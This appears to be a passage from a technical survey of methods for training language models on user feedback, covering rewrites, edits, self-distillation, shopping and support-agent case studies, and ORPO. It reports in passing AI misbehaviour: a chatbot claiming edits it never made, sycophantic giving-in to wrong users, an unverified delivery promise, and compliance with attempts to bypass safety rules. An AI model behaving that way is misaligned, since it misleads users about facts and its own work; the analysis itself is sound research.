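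Even knowing which replies had drawn complaints helped little. Liu and colleagues compared training models on new answers to requests that had led to complaints with training them on new answers to random requests. The random requests gave slightly better results in all four WildBench comparisons. On MT-Bench, using the requests that had led to complaints helped Vicuna but not Mistral.

Training on approval and disapproval alone, using KTO, also had mixed results. It left Vicuna's MT-Bench score at 6.09 with the LMSYS data and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. Users' praise may be part of the problem, since many of the LMSYS prompts that led to it were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, and users thanked the model for complying.

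The 19% figure probably understates how good guided rewrites are. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had Gemini 3 Flash repair them. It fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without, but a stronger Gemini model, acting as judge, preferred the repairs made without feedback by 37.8% to 27.2%, and the rest were ties. Feedback led to more substantive changes, while the judge tended to favour stylistic ones.

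Judge bias explains the losses on WildBench less well, because a model that acts on wishes nobody expressed should score lower there.

### Does filtering explain the difference?

RLHI depended heavily on its quality filter for rewrites, whereas Liu and colleagues describe no such filter. Jin and colleagues report that guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the standard benchmarks without the filter, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with it. The gains with the filter don't quite match those in the main results, but the filter's effect is too large for the mismatch to matter much.

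Filtering therefore probably explains why RLHI's training worked at all, but it explains less about why the complaints were useful. If filtering had removed the noise and left a generally helpful signal, rewrites guided by complaints should also have clearly beaten rewrites from scratch on the standard benchmarks, and they barely did. The researchers also didn't report results for the from-scratch baseline without filtering, so the filter may have helped by selecting better replies, whether or not a complaint had prompted them.

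The personas are a better explanation. In the earlier example of the vegan who asks for a pasta recipe, Liu and colleagues' method would teach the model to give everyone the vegan version. RLHI puts the persona in the context, so the model can learn to give vegan recipes to people whose history suggests they want them. This behaviour earns a higher score on RLHI's main test. The two studies also differed in training method and in the model that wrote the replies, and nobody has repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment with RLHI's filter.

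RLHI's filter may discard some good rewrites because its reward model gets a general persona instead of the user's specific complaint. In *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 often preferred a model's ordinary answer to one written to suit the user, but its choices fitted users' wishes better once the researchers gave it a checklist of those wishes. They then used the checklist to filter pairs from smaller models, because only about half of these models' "preferred" replies matched what the user had asked for.

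Training on user feedback can lower a model's score even after a language model has filtered the feedback. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) used a model to remove uninformative feedback and rewrite the remaining replies. On tasks with short requests and long replies, training Qwen3-8B on the resulting pairs lowered its score from 74.4 to 70.4 with DPO and to 70.0 with supervised fine-tuning. On tasks with short requests and short replies, both methods raised its score. The researchers argue that feedback far from a model's predictions may be useful or just noise, and that the model cannot reliably distinguish the two.

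The UNO system groups similar conversations and has the model predict what users will want before it reads their feedback. If the predictions are close to the feedback, UNO trains on the pairs with DPO and a supervised term. If they aren't, or if the training doesn't help, UNO trains a critic to predict the likely complaint, and the model revises its draft before replying. This raised the score to 77.1, but made replies take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average. The feedback in this test came from simulated users.

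### Noise that looks like clear feedback

Clear feedback can be among the most harmful to train on. Peng and colleagues trained their reward model on about 186,000 user reactions, after correcting 572 cases in which users had objected to a justified refusal. Without this correction, which affected 0.3% of the data, the model's accuracy at preferring refusals to unsafe replies fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

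RLHI instructs the model to keep its rewrites safe, so when a user complains about a justified refusal, the rewrite should be another refusal. The original and the rewrite would then form a pair of refusals, the kind of data that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often in Razin and colleagues' experiment. RLHI's length filter probably removes most such pairs, since refusals tend to be short.

Users' thanks can also be misleading. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) repeatedly trained small models on attempts that seemed to have simulated users' approval. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. A classifier identified their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the system. In the booking example, a customer might thank the system for changing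 the flight and discover at the airport that it hadn't. RLHI's rewrites don't rely on thanks, but they miss every failure that the user hasn't noticed.

### Edits as a cleaner signal

When users edit a reply themselves, developers don't have to guess which message was a complaint or what a better reply would be. They can use the edit as a target or a preference pair, or use Misra and colleagues' edit cost. In the booking example, changing "cannot" to "can" and adding "at no charge" makes four word changes to a seven-word reply, a cost of 0.57. The weakness of this measure is that it gives the three added words three times the weight of the change that reversed the meaning.

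Misra and colleagues proved that each use suits different conditions. Imitating edits works well if people often edit all the way to an ideal reply, or if the model's replies are already close to ideal. Otherwise, some error can remain no matter how much data there is. Preference training avoids this remaining error, but the pairs must cover the kinds of reply the trained model might give. Learning from cost works best when the cost is easy to predict and the model already produces ideal replies reasonably often. The researchers did not test the cost version because it was hard to implement.

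In their experiments with simulated editors, the best training method varied with the task and with how thoroughly people edited. One solution was to train several models and let a simple algorithm choose among them during use. The algorithm favours the model whose replies have needed the least editing, but gives a bonus to models it has rarely tried:

score = average edit cost − α · √(log t / n)

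Here t is the number of requests so far, n is how often the algorithm has used that model, and α sets the size of the bonus. The model with the lowest score writes the next reply.

The researchers measured how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting, across two tasks and two kinds of editor. This gap was 0.87 for DPO, 0.58 for supervised fine-tuning, and 0.16 for both the combined loss and the algorithm. The algorithm also had the smallest worst-case gap when a different language model played the user. It can't beat a single model that is always ahead, because it sends some requests to the other models.

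*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how real edits improved a Tencent product that suggests code as developers type. The software records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the developer has finished with the gap between them, and uses the code in that gap as the target. A language model trims the target to the length of a useful suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe code. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples.

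Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside users accepted 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with the new one. These were real users, but the monthly figures only compare acceptance before and after the improvements, so other changes to the product could have contributed.

Imitation probably suits code because developers usually have to keep editing until the program works, like the thorough editors in Misra and colleagues' experiments. But Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a quick workaround the developer never meant as a good answer. Chat users have even less reason to finish an edit, since someone who only wanted to know whether a flight can move to Sunday doesn't need a polished reply.

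## Self-distillation: learning from the user's next message without a rewritten reply

RLHI learns from users' follow-up messages by having one model rewrite the reply and another check the rewrite. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that needs neither step. The model scores the original reply twice, once with the user's next message in its prompt and once without, and trains on the difference between the scores.

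This is a form of *self-distillation*. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model gives to each token. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, in this case the user's follow-up message and an instruction to use it as a guide.

### How one complaint changes each token

In the paper's example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Each token of the reply then gets an *advantage*:

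advantage = log p(token | context, follow-up message, reply so far) − log p(token | context, reply so far)

The probabilities below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.30 | 0.36 | +0.18 |
| "," | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |

Training then minimises a sum over the tokens of the reply:

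loss = −Σ advantage · log p(token | context, reply so far)

The software holds the advantages fixed during each training step. If they were all 1, the step would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reply. Because they can be negative, training can make the comma less likely, which favours stopping after "YES", even though nobody wrote that one-word answer.

The comma probably gets most of the negative advantage. Once the reply reads "YES, water", the next word is likely to be "is" whether or not the user complained, so the advantage of "is" should be close to zero. The method is attractive for small corrections because a token's advantage is large only if the complaint changes its probability, whereas DPO can spread its updates over tokens that the good and bad replies share. If a customer answers "You cannot move this booking to Sunday" with "The fare rules say I can", the word "cannot"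 should get a large negative advantage and "Sunday" almost none.

A fuller version of the loss compares the two complete probability distributions at each position, so it can directly raise the probability of tokens that are missing from the reply, such as the marker that ends it. The experiments used the version above, which needs less compute and gives the same update on average when the model being trained wrote the reply.

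### Results on real conversations

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat that shows signs of user feedback. These conversations contained about 50,000 replies that were followed by another user message. ChatGPT had written the replies, so the data was off-policy. Unlike in RLHI, though, each complaint was paired with the reply it was about.

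Each cell gives the score before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 / 46.1 | 81.9 / 83.2 | 9.0 / 7.8 | 58.1 / 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 / 51.9 | 83.9 / 85.0 | 14.0 / 15.5 | 62.5 / 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, supervised version | 34.3 / 35.2 | 80.2 / 80.6 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 23.7 / 24.0 |
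| Olmo3-7B, DPO version | 50.4 / 51.8 | 80.2 / 80.4 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 28.4 / 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat data | 49.3 / 50.7 | 83.9 / 84.5 | 14.0 / 13.4 | 62.5 / 62.4 |

The gains are small, except for Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. They don't come from copying ChatGPT, since supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT's replies cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9. The researchers didn't compare their method with training on rewrites, so the results don't show which makes better use of a complaint.

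To test the effect of unhelpful messages, the researchers replaced the selected conversations with the same number of random ones, and the gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 2.6 points to 1.4 (last row of the table). They also looked at token advantages for individual messages. After the model had drafted an email, the unrelated question "What is 27*4?" left nearly every token's advantage close to zero. A request to rewrite a draft in a formal tone gave large negative advantages to words like "Hey" and "Quick".

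Irrelevant messages therefore seem to do little harm. Relevant ones can still teach the model a preference that not all users share, as with the vegan who asked for a pasta recipe.

The researchers treat this kind of learning as a benefit when a model serves one person. In a test on summaries, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly writing. It also acted as the judge, and chose the trained Qwen3-4B over the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. It was instructed to ignore factual accuracy, so the experiment measures only style. When the simulated user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted to the new ones.

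### LOFA: complaints and purchases in a shopping app

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation to a narrower task, using logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant run by the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their method, LOFA, first uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort each follow-up message into one of five categories and explain what probably went wrong.

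| Category | What the user does | Examples collected |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit criticism | Points out that the reply broke a stated requirement | 673 |
| Implicit deduction | Adds a requirement that the system could have inferred | 5,413 |
| Pure negative feedback | Rejects the suggestions without saying what to change | 1,987 |
| Comparative preference | Compares products in a way that reveals a preference | 176 |
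| Topic shift or abandonment | Changes the subject or gives up | Discarded |

About two-thirds of the examples depend on DeepSeek's judgement that the system could have inferred a requirement from the user's profile, the conversation or common sense. That is easier to conclude once the user has stated the requirement. If DeepSeek classifies too many requirements as inferable, LOFA will train the assistant to assume things that most customers don't want.

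Silence can count as feedback too. When a conversation ends, a note of whether the customer bought anything takes the place of the next message. In one published example, a customer who neither replied nor bought anything is treated as having completely rejected the suggestions, although they might have been interrupted.

The student in LOFA is Qwen3-8B with what the live system would have: the customer's profile, the conversation and the product search results. The teacher is the same model with four additions, which are the old reply, the customer's next message, the category and DeepSeek's explanation. The student writes a fresh reply and the teacher scores it at each position. The loss is the average over positions of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

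divergence at one position = Σ p_student(token) · log [p_student(token) / p_teacher(token)]

Suppose there are only two possible next words. The student gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.60 and "today" 0.40, while the teacher gives them 0.15 and 0.85. The divergence is 0.53, and it would be zero if their probabilities matched. The customer's complaint was about the old reply, so it may not fit the student's new one. Including the old reply in the teacher's input should help, because it contains what the customer was objecting to.

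Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on purchases, in a separate stage. They took about 7,000 sessions that ended in a sale and used GRPO to train the model to rank the purchased product highly. The reward is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. It is 0 if the product is outside the top ten and −1 if the reply is badly formatted.

| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Replies that resolved the customer's issue, according to DeepSeek |
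|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on selected logs | 28.7% | 40.6% |
| Self-distillation only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Purchases, then self-distillation | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Training on purchases mostly improved how well the model ranked products, while self-distillation on follow-up messages mostly improved how well it addressed customers' concerns. Adding purchase training to self-distillation raised the score for addressing concerns by only 0.1 points.

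These results come from held-out logs rather than live users, and DeepSeek-V3.2 both labelled the feedback and judged the replies. Its judgments look uneven, as the untrained model resolved 78% of the purely negative cases but only 46% of those with an implied requirement. This is probably because a reply is easier to accept when the customer never said what was wrong. On the 65 test cases of explicit criticism, self-distillation alone did no better or worse than the untrained model.

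Zhang and colleagues present one worrying example as a success. A customer wanted only outfits "that can be delivered today", and the original assistant recommended sets marked as arriving tomorrow. The trained model recommended two of the same brands and promised express delivery within 30 minutes. DeepSeek marked the issue as resolved, but the published example doesn't show whether the promise was true.

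### Six rounds with real people

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) repeatedly had a model talk with paid crowdworkers and learn from the conversations. Offline tests can't show the effects of this loop. Their method learns from ordinary follow-up messages without asking for feedback, as self-distillation does here, but it labels messages and fine-tunes the model on the results.

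In a picture game, a person and a model both saw ten abstract shapes, and the person had to describe three to five of them so that the model would select exactly those. People reacted as they played, with remarks like "good" or "try again". The researchers first trained the model, IDEFICS2-8B, on just 25 games between humans. After each round of about 330 games, the original version of IDEFICS2-8B used the conversations to label each move as good or bad. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the moves labelled good from all the rounds so far.

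The share of games completed rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds, compared with 100% for pairs of humans, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. Progress stalled in the fourth and fifth rounds. People might have become better at describing shapes to the model, so the researchers put the first version back into service during the last round. It completed only 33% of its games, which rules out user adaptation as the main explanation for the improvement.

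The self-feeding chatbot, by contrast, got worse when it trained on its own apparently successful replies. In the picture game, the person knows the answer and can see which shapes the model has selected, so a move marked "good" is usually right. Human annotators judged that more than 90% of the moves the labeller marked as good had drawn a positive or neutral reaction.

Training on the good moves alone also worked better than methods that used the bad ones, including KTO. A "bad" label rules out one selection but leaves a huge number of alternatives. This should be less of a problem for self-distillation because it uses the content of the complaint, so a teacher can learn which shape to favour from a message like "No, the one that looks like a bat".

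The experiment cost $11,180 and involved 7,230 games across six versions of the method. The strong result came on a narrow task. Chen and colleagues say the model improved only at this game and probably lost some of its other abilities.

### OpenClaw-RL: training while the agent is in use

The picture-game model stayed fixed within each round. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the rounds and updates the model while people are using it. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, an AI agent that works on a person's own computer. One server answers requests, a second evaluates earlier replies and a third trains the model, so users don't have to wait. In the main experiments, a training step began after every 16 samples.

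The judge uses each next message to assign a score of +1, 0 or −1, decided by a majority of several votes. If the message also contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge writes a short hint. Reinforcement learning uses the score, and self-distillation adds the hint to the teacher's prompt.

A poor hint can make the teacher's token probabilities very different from the student's and make training unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several hints and choose the one for which the teacher's most likely tokens best match the student's. They also limit each change in log-probability, to between −1 and +1 in the OpenClaw tests. With these limits, the comma's −1.39 would become −1, and the +0.18 for "YES" would stay the same.

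In the tests, Qwen3-32B simulated three users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The table shows how many sessions passed before a session's first reply suited the user three times in a row. Mem0 and Cognee keep a memory of past sessions without changing the model's weights.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each |
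|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Using hints alone was the slowest method, perhaps because many messages contain no usable hint, but adding hints to scores helped. For a single user, the full method was no faster than a memory tool, which is easier to inspect and undo. The full method had an advantage when several users shared a model.

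These preferences were also unusually simple, since software could check them by looking for bold text, counting tokens or finding phrases like "well done!" It is unclear whether the method can learn something like a company's refund policy this quickly. Updating so often also leaves little time to test each version before customers use it.

### MIMESIS: a simulated user who can be difficult

Wang and colleagues used simulated users because real ones are slow and expensive, but general-purpose models are poor substitutes. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82–84% of the time with three leading models playing the user. The models were easier to serve because they had learned to be clear and helpful.

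Phan and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained a model called MIMESIS to act as a user. It first learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples. They then trained it on 2,155 conversations in which users had reported what they were thinking, so that it would produce a private thought before each message. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as judging replies by an unstated standard, changing the requirements partway through and refusing to answer clarifying questions. On τ-bench, success rates with the larger version of MIMESIS as the user differed from those with human users by about 7 percentage points on average across difficulty levels, compared with 19 for GPT-5.5.

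The researchers then froze the simulator and used it to train an agent. A coaching model turns the simulated user's private thought and next message into a short note on how the agent could have done better. The teacher reads this note when it scores the agent's reply. Each token gets a weight:

weight = σ(5 · advantage)

The loss is the token's negative log-probability times this weight. An advantage of +0.18 gives a weight of 0.71, zero gives 0.5 and −1.39 gives about 0.001. Unlike the method in the water example, this one never directly lowers a token's probability, though a separate reward for completing the task can.

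Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.1 points across eight sets of tasks. Training with MIMESIS raised this to 29.5, and adding the coaching notes raised it to 31.1. The order was the same when each of nine other models played the user in the test. However, all nine users were simulated, so the improvement may not fully carry over to people.

MIMESIS also loses or exaggerates some human behaviour. A judge could still tell its conversations from real ones about 89% of the time. In one retail task, a customer who disliked sharing personal information asked why the system needed a name and postcode, and then supplied them. MIMESIS, playing the same customer, kept refusing and asked for a transfer. An agent trained on many such conversations might learn to give up on people who only needed an explanation. A frozen simulator also can't reproduce new complaints, such as those real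 customers will make about outdated answers after an airline changes its fares.

### When the user is wrong

Suppose the fare in the booking example doesn't allow changes. The system correctly replies, "You cannot move this booking to Sunday," and the customer answers, "Yes I can, I did it last month." If this message sways the model, the probability of "cannot" might fall from 0.60 to 0.15, which gives an advantage of −1.39. A customer who was right could have produced the same number, because the advantage measures how far the message moved the model's prediction, regardless of whether the message contained better information or just pressure.

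The mistake can also spread to other customers. A chatbot that gives in during an argument still gives the next customer the correct answer at first. Self-distillation changes that first answer, so the chatbot could start promising free changes to people who never argued. Excessive agreement, which OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o in 2025, could then appear as a confident factual error, with no sign that it came from agreeing with a customer.

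*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* acknowledges that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from manipulation, but doesn't test it with misleading messages. The most reassuring indirect evidence is that Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But nobody argues with the model in that test, and nothing suggests that the training conversations contained many false corrections.

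The paper's mathematical argument doesn't rule out harm from mistaken users either. It shows that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the reward of the user who is talking, and a mistaken user may be happiest with a wrong answer. One of the assumptions is that the model treats the next message as Bayesian evidence. If it literally did, a complaint about a long reply would make that reply more probable, because the complaint is evidence that the reply was long. In practice, the method works because the model treats the message as an instruction, which is also why a false message can do damage.

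Several of the other experiments avoided the problem by design. In the picture game, the person always knew the right shapes. The simulated users of OpenClaw-RL mostly wanted a certain style, and they couldn't be wrong about their own taste. But the simulated student wanted help hiding the use of AI, and the system treated this as another preference to satisfy.

More realistic simulated users could make the problem worse. Phan and colleagues describe a chatbot that told an English learner it had added missing commas when it hadn't. The real user thanked the chatbot and moved on, and so did MIMESIS when simulating the user. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the same role, all pointed out the mistake. MIMESIS imitated the user more accurately, but an agent wouldn't learn from its reaction to stop claiming edits it hadn't made.

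A developer can give the teacher information besides the user's claims. LOFA's teacher sees the product search results, and a travel company's teacher could see the fare rules. The model would then have a reason to keep "cannot" when the customer is mistaken, though LOFA's delivery promise suggests that access to the facts may not be enough. The paper that introduced the original method suggests adding principles to the teacher's prompt about how to interpret feedback, but does not test this. Evidence from outside the conversation depends less on what the user says. For example, OpenClaw-RL can also learn from the output of software tools, which would show that a test failed even if the user insisted that the code works.

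A company can also look for the problem before training, because computing the advantages only requires scoring each reply twice. Engineers could collect old chats in which the customer was provably wrong and count how often the correct word gets a negative advantage.

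## Airbnb: corrections from customer support staff

A customer may be wrong about the fare rules, but a support worker can look them up and has to send a usable answer anyway. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe how Airbnb collected training labels from its support staff while they served real customers. ("Agent" in the title means a support worker.)

Airbnb already had a system that suggested replies to its staff. People had labelled its training data offline, using spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and each model update took three months. In the 2025 pilot, 40 workers labelled more than 5,000 live cases at about 11 cases each per day, which amounts to about 11 working days for the full team. The workers served US customers through a messaging channel that allowed hours for a reply, so they had time to label before answering.

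### One case, from the screen to the training set

Suppose the request to move a booking to Sunday reaches this system. One model searches about ten thousand documents for relevant passages, a second ranks the results, and a third, the generator, writes replies using the best ones. The worker sees two suggestions in random order, possibly from different models. One refuses the change and the other offers it at no charge. The worker then completes four steps:

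1. **Compare the replies.** The worker marks the second as slightly better, better or significantly better.
2. **Say whether they used it, and why.** They might adopt it because it applies the right policy.
3. **Judge the sources.** The policy on date changes is relevant, but a guide to refunds is not.
4. **Name missing knowledge.** The worker relied on the conditions of this particular fare, which the system had not retrieved.

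Human experts and a language model compare these labels with what the worker told the customer. They might find that a worker rejected a suggestion for its formatting and then used the same formatting, or called a policy irrelevant and then quoted it. After filtering, the labels go to different parts of the system.

| Label | What it becomes | Model it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | A preference pair | Generator |
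| Adoption and reasons | A filter on the pairs, and material for evaluation | Generator |
| Relevance of sources | Positive and negative examples | Search and ranking |
| Missing knowledge | Documents the system should have found | Search and ranking |

Like the component corrections in FITS, the labels on sources and missing knowledge address the cause of a bad reply rather than its wording.

### ORPO: fine-tuning and preferences in one loss

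Airbnb trained the generator, a Mixtral model from the French company Mistral, with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed the method to do supervised fine-tuning and preference training at the same time. It starts from P, the model's average probability per token for a reply (strictly, the geometric mean), and turns it into odds:

odds = P / (1 − P)

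loss = −log P_chosen + λ · [−log σ(log(odds_chosen / odds_rejected))]

The first term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen reply. The second term falls as the odds of the chosen reply rise relative to those of the rejected one, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. These made-up probabilities for the booking pair show how the terms combine when λ is 0.1.

| P, chosen reply | P, rejected reply | First term | Second term before weighting | Total loss |
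|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.785 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.357 | 0.251 | 0.382 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.916 | 0.318 | 0.948 |

Both replies are less likely in the last row than in the first, but the gap between them has widened in favour of the correction. DPO's loss would fall here, whereas ORPO's rises because of its supervised term.

ORPO includes the odds term because fine-tuning on good replies can also make bad ones more likely. When Hong, Lee and Thorne fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen replies from a preference dataset, the probability of the rejected replies rose too. When they added the odds term, it fell. ORPO also needs no reference model, which saves memory and halves the number of model runs per batch.

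In the original tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a separate reward model scored ORPO's replies above DPO's 70.9% of the time on one dataset and 57.8% on another. With a model a tenth of that size, ORPO's replies scored higher less than half the time on both datasets. Zhao and colleagues don't compare the two methods on Airbnb's labels, so their results measure the combined effect of the labels and ORPO.

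### What improved

The table compares the system before retraining with versions trained on the offline labels and on the live ones.

| Measure | Before | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
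| Share of the top eight that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

The helpfulness score combines a model trained on workers' preferences with GPT-4's answers to seven yes-or-no prompts. Each agreed with expert judgements about 80% of the time. The offline labels had already produced 60% of the gain in helpfulness, so the live labels added fairly little.

Citation correctness is the number of documents that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either cited. If the model cites documents a and b, and the person cites a, c and d, the score is 1/4. The score rose 38%, from 0.097 to 0.134, but the model and the person still mostly cited different documents.

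In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's replies 60% of the time and the old system's 33%. Workers' adoption of suggestions rose by 4.5%, which is probably a relative increase, like the pilot's other main figures. Zhao and colleagues don't give the adoption rate itself.

Updates took weeks instead of three months. Some of that speedup presumably came from automating retraining and evaluation, which a company could do without labels from its support workers.

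The comparison with offline labels probably favoured models trained on live labels, because the test cases also came from the live labelling. Live labels did match workers' actual replies better than offline labels did (agreement was 0.83 against 0.64 for preferences, and 0.92 against 0.44 for source relevance). But in a later experiment with the live tool, agreement on preferences was only about 0.67, so the advantage for preferences may be small.

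### Preferred replies and adopted replies

Zhao and colleagues also tested which preference labels to train on. "Clear preferences" below are those marked better or significantly better.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, adopted replies only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone gave the largest gain in helpfulness but made citations worse. Keeping only replies that workers had adopted reversed the decline in citation quality but lost two-thirds of the helpfulness gain. A likely reason is that workers can prefer a clear, friendly reply without checking its sources, but have to take responsibility for a reply they send to a customer.

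Adoption also varies between workers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-suggested messages in an experiment with 5,940 new support workers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Among those with access to the tool, 17.9% never used a suggestion and 6.2% used one in every chat. Newer workers and those with lower customer ratings used the tool more. Workers sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them.

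A company that trained only on adopted suggestions from such a tool would get a disproportionate share of its training data from less experienced staff. Airbnb's workers had to label the cases they handled, which should reduce this problem, but some workers may still adopt replies more readily than others. For future versions in which labeling is optional, Zhao and colleagues propose weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of being collected. If experienced workers label one case in ten and new workers label one in two, their labels would get weights of 10 and 2.

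### What the language-model filter did

A language model also removed labelled examples that looked unreliable, such as replies that did not follow the system's instructions or labels that contradicted what the worker did. It removed 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the generator.

With the filter, the search model found 70.8% of the relevant documents, up from 67.0% without it, and citation correctness rose from 0.112 to 0.131. Helpfulness barely changed (0.703 with the filter, 0.696 without) and response correctness stayed at 0.880, so discarding a third of the generator's examples did no measurable harm.

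Without the filter, the models trained on live labels had the same scores, to three decimal places, as those trained on offline labels on both search measures and citation correctness. If the figures are right, the live labels gave an advantage on these measures only after filtering. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, though, so some numbers may have been copied from one table to the other.

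Zhao and colleagues report a correlation above 0.90 between a language model reviewer's verdicts and human ones, but this is weaker support for relying on the model than it first appears. The figure matches the correlation across only eight averages, for four labelling steps under two conditions. It shows that the same steps were difficult for the model and for people, who could still disagree about many individual cases.

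*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that turns workers' edits to its notes into preference pairs, but only when a language model and human reviewers find a clear improvement. This filter removes edits that merely reflect one person's taste.

### Mixing old and new corrections

Airbnb retrains every few weeks, and training on a mixture of old and new labels worked better than training on new labels alone. The mixture raised the share of relevant documents in the top eight by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones. The gain on recent cases suggests that old labels not only keep the model from forgetting but also make it less likely to overfit to a small new batch.

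The best mix of old and new data differed between models. The generator received equal amounts of each, while the ranking model did best with twice as much new data as old. The ranking model also needed labels that workers and reviewers agreed on, whereas the search model benefited from including disputed labels.

A larger experiment shows why the amount of old data matters. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) trained a system at the technology company T-Tech to operate the software that the company's support workers use. The system predicts the next action, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or sending a message, and workers accept or correct important actions. The researchers combined logs of ordinary work with a week of corrections.

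| Examples from old logs | New corrections | Accuracy on ordinary actions | Accuracy where workers had rejected a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.3% | 14.9% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.1% | 20.0% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.5% | 25.7% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.1% | 25.7% |

The scores in the last column are low partly because the test consists of cases an earlier model got wrong. Adding corrections raised the score on these cases by almost 11 points, with hardly any loss on ordinary actions. Cutting the old data to 40,000 examples lowered both scores, so giving corrections a larger share of the training data did not make the model better at learning from them.

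Many of the corrections were also noisy. The researchers analysed 9,370 rejected actions and estimated that 37.2% reflected a worker's preference or an optional step. Preference training on single actions brought no gain, which they attribute partly to this noise. They instead used the accept-or-reject decisions to train a critic, a model that estimates whether an action is right.

### Less labelling or fewer interventions?

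Airbnb's pilot got labels into a new model faster, but labelling still took a lot of work. The typical times for the four steps add up to nearly six minutes per case, while the averages, which include some very slow cases, add up to almost 16. At 11 cases a day, each worker spent about one hour labelling by the first figure and nearly three by the second. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that these workers stayed about as productive as other staff, but warn that labelling could become tiring over a longer period.

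Zhao and colleagues also tested whether workers could label after replying to the customer, using about 2,000 cases. Waiting made almost no difference to the first three steps, but for missing knowledge, agreement with reviewers fell from 76.5% to 63.9%, perhaps because workers forget what they looked up. The researchers therefore recommend recording missing knowledge immediately where possible and leaving the rest until later, which makes labelling easier to fit around live chats.

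The pilot did not measure how often or how much workers had to intervene. A worker handled every case, and a higher adoption rate doesn't show how much workers edited the replies they used. Zhao and colleagues leave editing, customer satisfaction and the time to resolve a case for future work.

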